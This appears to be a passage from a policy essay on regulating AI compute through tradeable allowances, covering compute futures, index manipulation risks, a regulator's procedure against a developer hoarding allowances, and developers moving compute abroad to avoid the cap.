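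A firm can also shift its computing to another company. Lifland warns that a company subject to limits on research could do that research with another company's publicly available AI models. In an allowance market, the provider of those models would surrender the allowances, and the first company would appear to need fewer than it did. This matters most under a cap on research, because the provider might record the work as ordinary customer use.

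### Compute futures

Futures on the rental price of chips would give firms another way to take a position. The exchange operator Intercontinental Exchange (ICE, 2026) announced plans for such contracts in May. CME Group followed in August with two, each representing a month's rent for one chip.

These contracts are still not trading on the big US exchanges. On 19 August the CFTC asked the public how exchanges could list compute futures safely, and it received more than 100 responses, according to Srinivasan. EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) reports that the CFTC extended its review of CME's contracts to 9 November, citing "novel or complex issues." The review now runs until 8 January 2027.

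However, four GPU compute futures contracts started trading on an EU-regulated venue on 3 December, according to a company press release, *Perpetuals.com and Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled GPU Compute Futures* (2026). They cover Nvidia's H100, H200, B200 and B300 chips and settle in cash every quarter.

Because these compute futures settle in cash, buying them does not give a firm any chips. But they could reward a firm for hoarding allowances. If developers cannot get allowances, they have less use for chips, and chip rents may fall. The firm could sell futures, keep allowances from its rivals, and profit from the fall.

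A's likely gain on futures is small compared with the cost of stockpiling. A CME-style contract covers one chip for a month, or about 730 hours, so if rents fall by $0.30 an hour, A gains about $219 on each contract it has sold. In an earlier example, buying 50 unnecessary allowances at auction cost A $350 million. To cover that, A would need to sell about 1.6 million contracts, more than a new futures market is likely to absorb. The monitor should still check A's futures, since a large short position would help explain why A refused to sell its allowances.

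A more immediate risk is manipulation of the price that settles the contracts. The CFTC notes that some compute price indexes depend partly on rates that cloud providers post themselves. A provider could change its posted rate, move capacity into or out of a marketplace the index covers, or delay a deal until after the index is calculated. The same concern applies to the Compute Desk indexes behind the new European contracts, which combine verified rentals with providers' published prices.

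The indexes also cover different rental terms. ICE's would track spot prices, for immediate use, while Compute Desk estimates the US rate for capacity reserved for a year. A developer that rents all its chips on long contracts might pay the same price even if the spot index doubled. A monitor should therefore check which kind of rent has risen before treating the increase as a sign that chips are scarce.

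The CFTC asks about five characteristics of compute that affect how easily someone could manipulate futures on it. Allowances would do better on most of them:

| Characteristic | Compute | Allowances |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Unused chip time is lost | Possible if the rules permit banking |
| Record of trades | Mostly private contracts | Registry of transfers, though some prices may be private |
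| Producers | A few dominant providers | One, the regulator |
| Interchangeable units | Not without adjusting for chip, region and contract | Yes |
| Standard price | Several private indexes | Public auction price |

Futures on the allowances would therefore be easier to supervise than futures on compute. But this comparison applies only to the original supply. Once a few developers own most of the allowances, they can still squeeze the others.

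The CFTC also asks whether exchanges should limit the size of positions, and how to estimate the supply available for delivery. *Great Question. Let's Break It Down* (Larsen, Littman and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide to the request, calls this unsettled for a commodity that nobody can store and that suppliers mostly commit through private deals. For allowances, the monitor could start with the registry total and subtract what firms need. In the invented market, that leaves 100 of the 1,100. Letting one trader buy futures for a quarter of the total, or 275, would be much too generous.

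### The records a monitor would need

No government has all the records that a compute monitor would use:

| Record | What it would show | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of owners | Each firm's allowances | Carbon markets only |
| Affiliate declarations | Which accounts one firm controls | Required in some carbon auctions; no general equivalent for compute |
| Bids and trades | Who buys, who sells and at what price | Carbon markets only |
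| Futures positions | Bets and commitments outside the registry | Reports on carbon futures; compute futures have only just started |
| Chip holdings | How many allowances a firm could use | No complete register; some US exporters must report shipments |
| Contracted capacity | Compute a firm controls without owning chips | Mostly private contracts; some checks on foreign data centers |
| Audited use | How much computing a firm did, and for what | Proposals |

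The US chip export rule of 16 November 2026 covers small parts of two rows in the table. ChinaTalk reports that sellers need a license to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports their shipments each month. Foreign data centers must answer questions about who their customers are, and the government treats any that refuse as potentially in violation. The rule also takes into account a customer's ultimate parent company and covers intermediaries that knowingly serve Chinese firms.

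These reports would help trace compute abroad, but they would not show how many allowances developer A needed. The rule does not currently cover data centers inside the United States, where a US cap would matter most. It also does not require an ongoing record of how customers use their chips. One exemption does depend on use. A Chinese company needs no license for chips that only rank or recommend content. ChinaTalk warns that the government could interpret this exemption too broadly, which suggests that a rule about use is hard to enforce without audits.

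A chip register would be the best place to start because it would help under almost any cap. *Plan A* includes one. As Astral Codex Ten explains, chip factories, large buyers and data centers would register with the government and submit to inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centers that train AI would also publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs.

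A register would also help auditors find the hidden chips that Lifland warns about. Even a perfect log of A's known data centers would be misleading if A also had a secret one.

### From a screen to a remedy

In the example, A holds 500 allowances and needs 350. The other firms hold 600 and need 650, so without A's surplus they are 50 short.

Each month the monitor would add up every firm's allowances, futures and cloud contracts, combine affiliates where appropriate, and run the pivotal test. A would fail it, but if the other developers' needs were 10 percent lower, they would need only 585 allowances and could manage without A. The monitor would therefore have reason to question A but not enough evidence to accuse it.

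The monitor would next write to A in confidence and give it, say, ten working days to explain. Suppose A replies that it needs 100 allowances for a training run in September and 50 as a safety margin. The monitor checks A's chips and cloud contracts and finds that A can use at most 400 allowances before the deadline. A has a plausible use for 50 of its 150 surplus allowances but cannot use the other 100 this year.

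A might answer that it wants those 100 for next year. The monitor would then open an investigation and ask for A's plans, job logs, messages about rivals, and any offers it had refused. The monitor would also test A's explanation by proposing a guaranteed loan of the allowances to B, C and E until A's run. If A accepted, there would be no shortage and no need to determine its motive. Refusing would count against A.

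The remedy should depend on how strong the evidence is. The regulator could make A offer 50 allowances at the next auction and keep the proceeds, without finding that A did anything wrong. Suppose that this is a mistake and A has to buy them back later for $1 million more each. A loses $50 million. If A is hoarding and the regulator does nothing, the other developers lose 50 units of computing worth at least $3 million each, or $150 million. If *p* is the probability that A is hoarding, a forced sale is worthwhile when

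*p* × 150 > (1 − *p*) × 50

This holds when *p* is above 25 percent. But if the sale would delay an important model and cost A $450 million, the threshold rises to 75 percent. The regulator should therefore try a loan before a forced sale, and set a higher standard of proof for a fine or a ban from auctions, since those punish A instead of just returning allowances to the market.

The process up to a forced sale should take no more than about two months, because B, C and E cannot plan their own runs while they wait. Cases about fines can take longer. A should also be able to appeal, and the regulator could hold the proceeds of a disputed sale until the appeal ends, so that a mistake is easier to reverse.

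### Trade secrets and political pressure

To run this procedure, the monitor would need to know when each developer planned to train its next model and how much compute it would use. A rival or a foreign government would value that information highly. The monitor could store the plans separately from firms' names, give few employees access, ban its staff from trading, and bar them from working for a developer soon after they leave. Leaks would still be possible. Even an anonymous notice of a forced sale might reveal that A had cancelled a project, because few other firms could have 50 allowances to spare.

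Astral Codex Ten argues that critics exaggerate the danger of chip regulation. It compares *Plan A*'s rules with the US system for addictive medicines, in which factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspections. A month's supply of Xanax still costs only $14, though the essay admits that the rules cause a lot of paperwork and occasional severe shortages. The comparison makes a chip register seem reasonable, but it is less reassuring about training plans, because the date of a rival's next model is much more useful to a competitor than a pharmacy's stock records.

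A false accusation could also seriously damage a developer that depends on investors and customers. The monitor should keep its questions confidential and name a firm publicly only after a formal finding. But outsiders then cannot tell whether the monitor treats all firms alike. To help with this, it could publish its thresholds in advance and later release the number of firms it questioned, how many it cleared and how long each case took.

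Published thresholds would also make political interference more visible. The new chip export rule shows the danger of giving officials too much discretion. ChinaTalk reports that the government will review each license application individually, with no stated criteria, and doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule strictly. A compute monitor with that much freedom could ignore A's surplus because A had powerful friends, or investigate D because D had criticized the government.

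The CFTC would be an awkward choice to enforce a cap meant to slow AI development, because it describes the United States as being in a race for global dominance in AI and cites a White House plan to improve the financial market for compute. That outlook may still suit an agency deciding whether to allow futures. An outside monitor on a long contract, as in RGGI, would be more independent, as long as the government could not dismiss it for an unwelcome finding.

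### Moving compute abroad

Developers might avoid the system by computing in countries without a cap. Chinese companies have used foreign data centers to get around limits on the chips they can buy. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of what it can use to train leading models, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. Data centers in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, that probably serve Chinese tenants added the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s between January and October 2026.

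Those companies were escaping a chip shortage, not the cost of allowances, so the figures do not predict how many developers a cap would drive abroad. They do show that large amounts of training can move within a year when the incentive is strong enough.

Relocation would also confuse the monitor. If A moves 150 units of computing abroad, its domestic need falls from 350 to 200 and its surplus rises from 150 to 300 allowances. The market's total need falls to 850, and its surplus rises from 100 to 250. The others are still 50 short if A refuses to sell. If A sells, allowances become plentiful and the cap appears to be working, although A computes as much as before.

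The regulator could prevent this by requiring allowances for everything a company and its affiliates compute, wherever the chips are. The export rule is a useful model because it focuses on the ultimate parent, so a developer could not avoid the requirement by opening a foreign subsidiary. Intermediaries would remain a problem. ChinaTalk describes a US criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, as a warning that compute can reach Chinese firms through companies that seem unconnected to them.

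A worldwide obligation would still not cover a foreign developer with no business in the capped country. Import rules could reach it only if it wanted to sell its models there, so a cap meant to limit dangerous training would need the cooperation of the countries that host most large data centers. A country acting alone could still use allowances to make its own developers more efficient, but it would have to set the cap loosely enough that they had little reason to leave.
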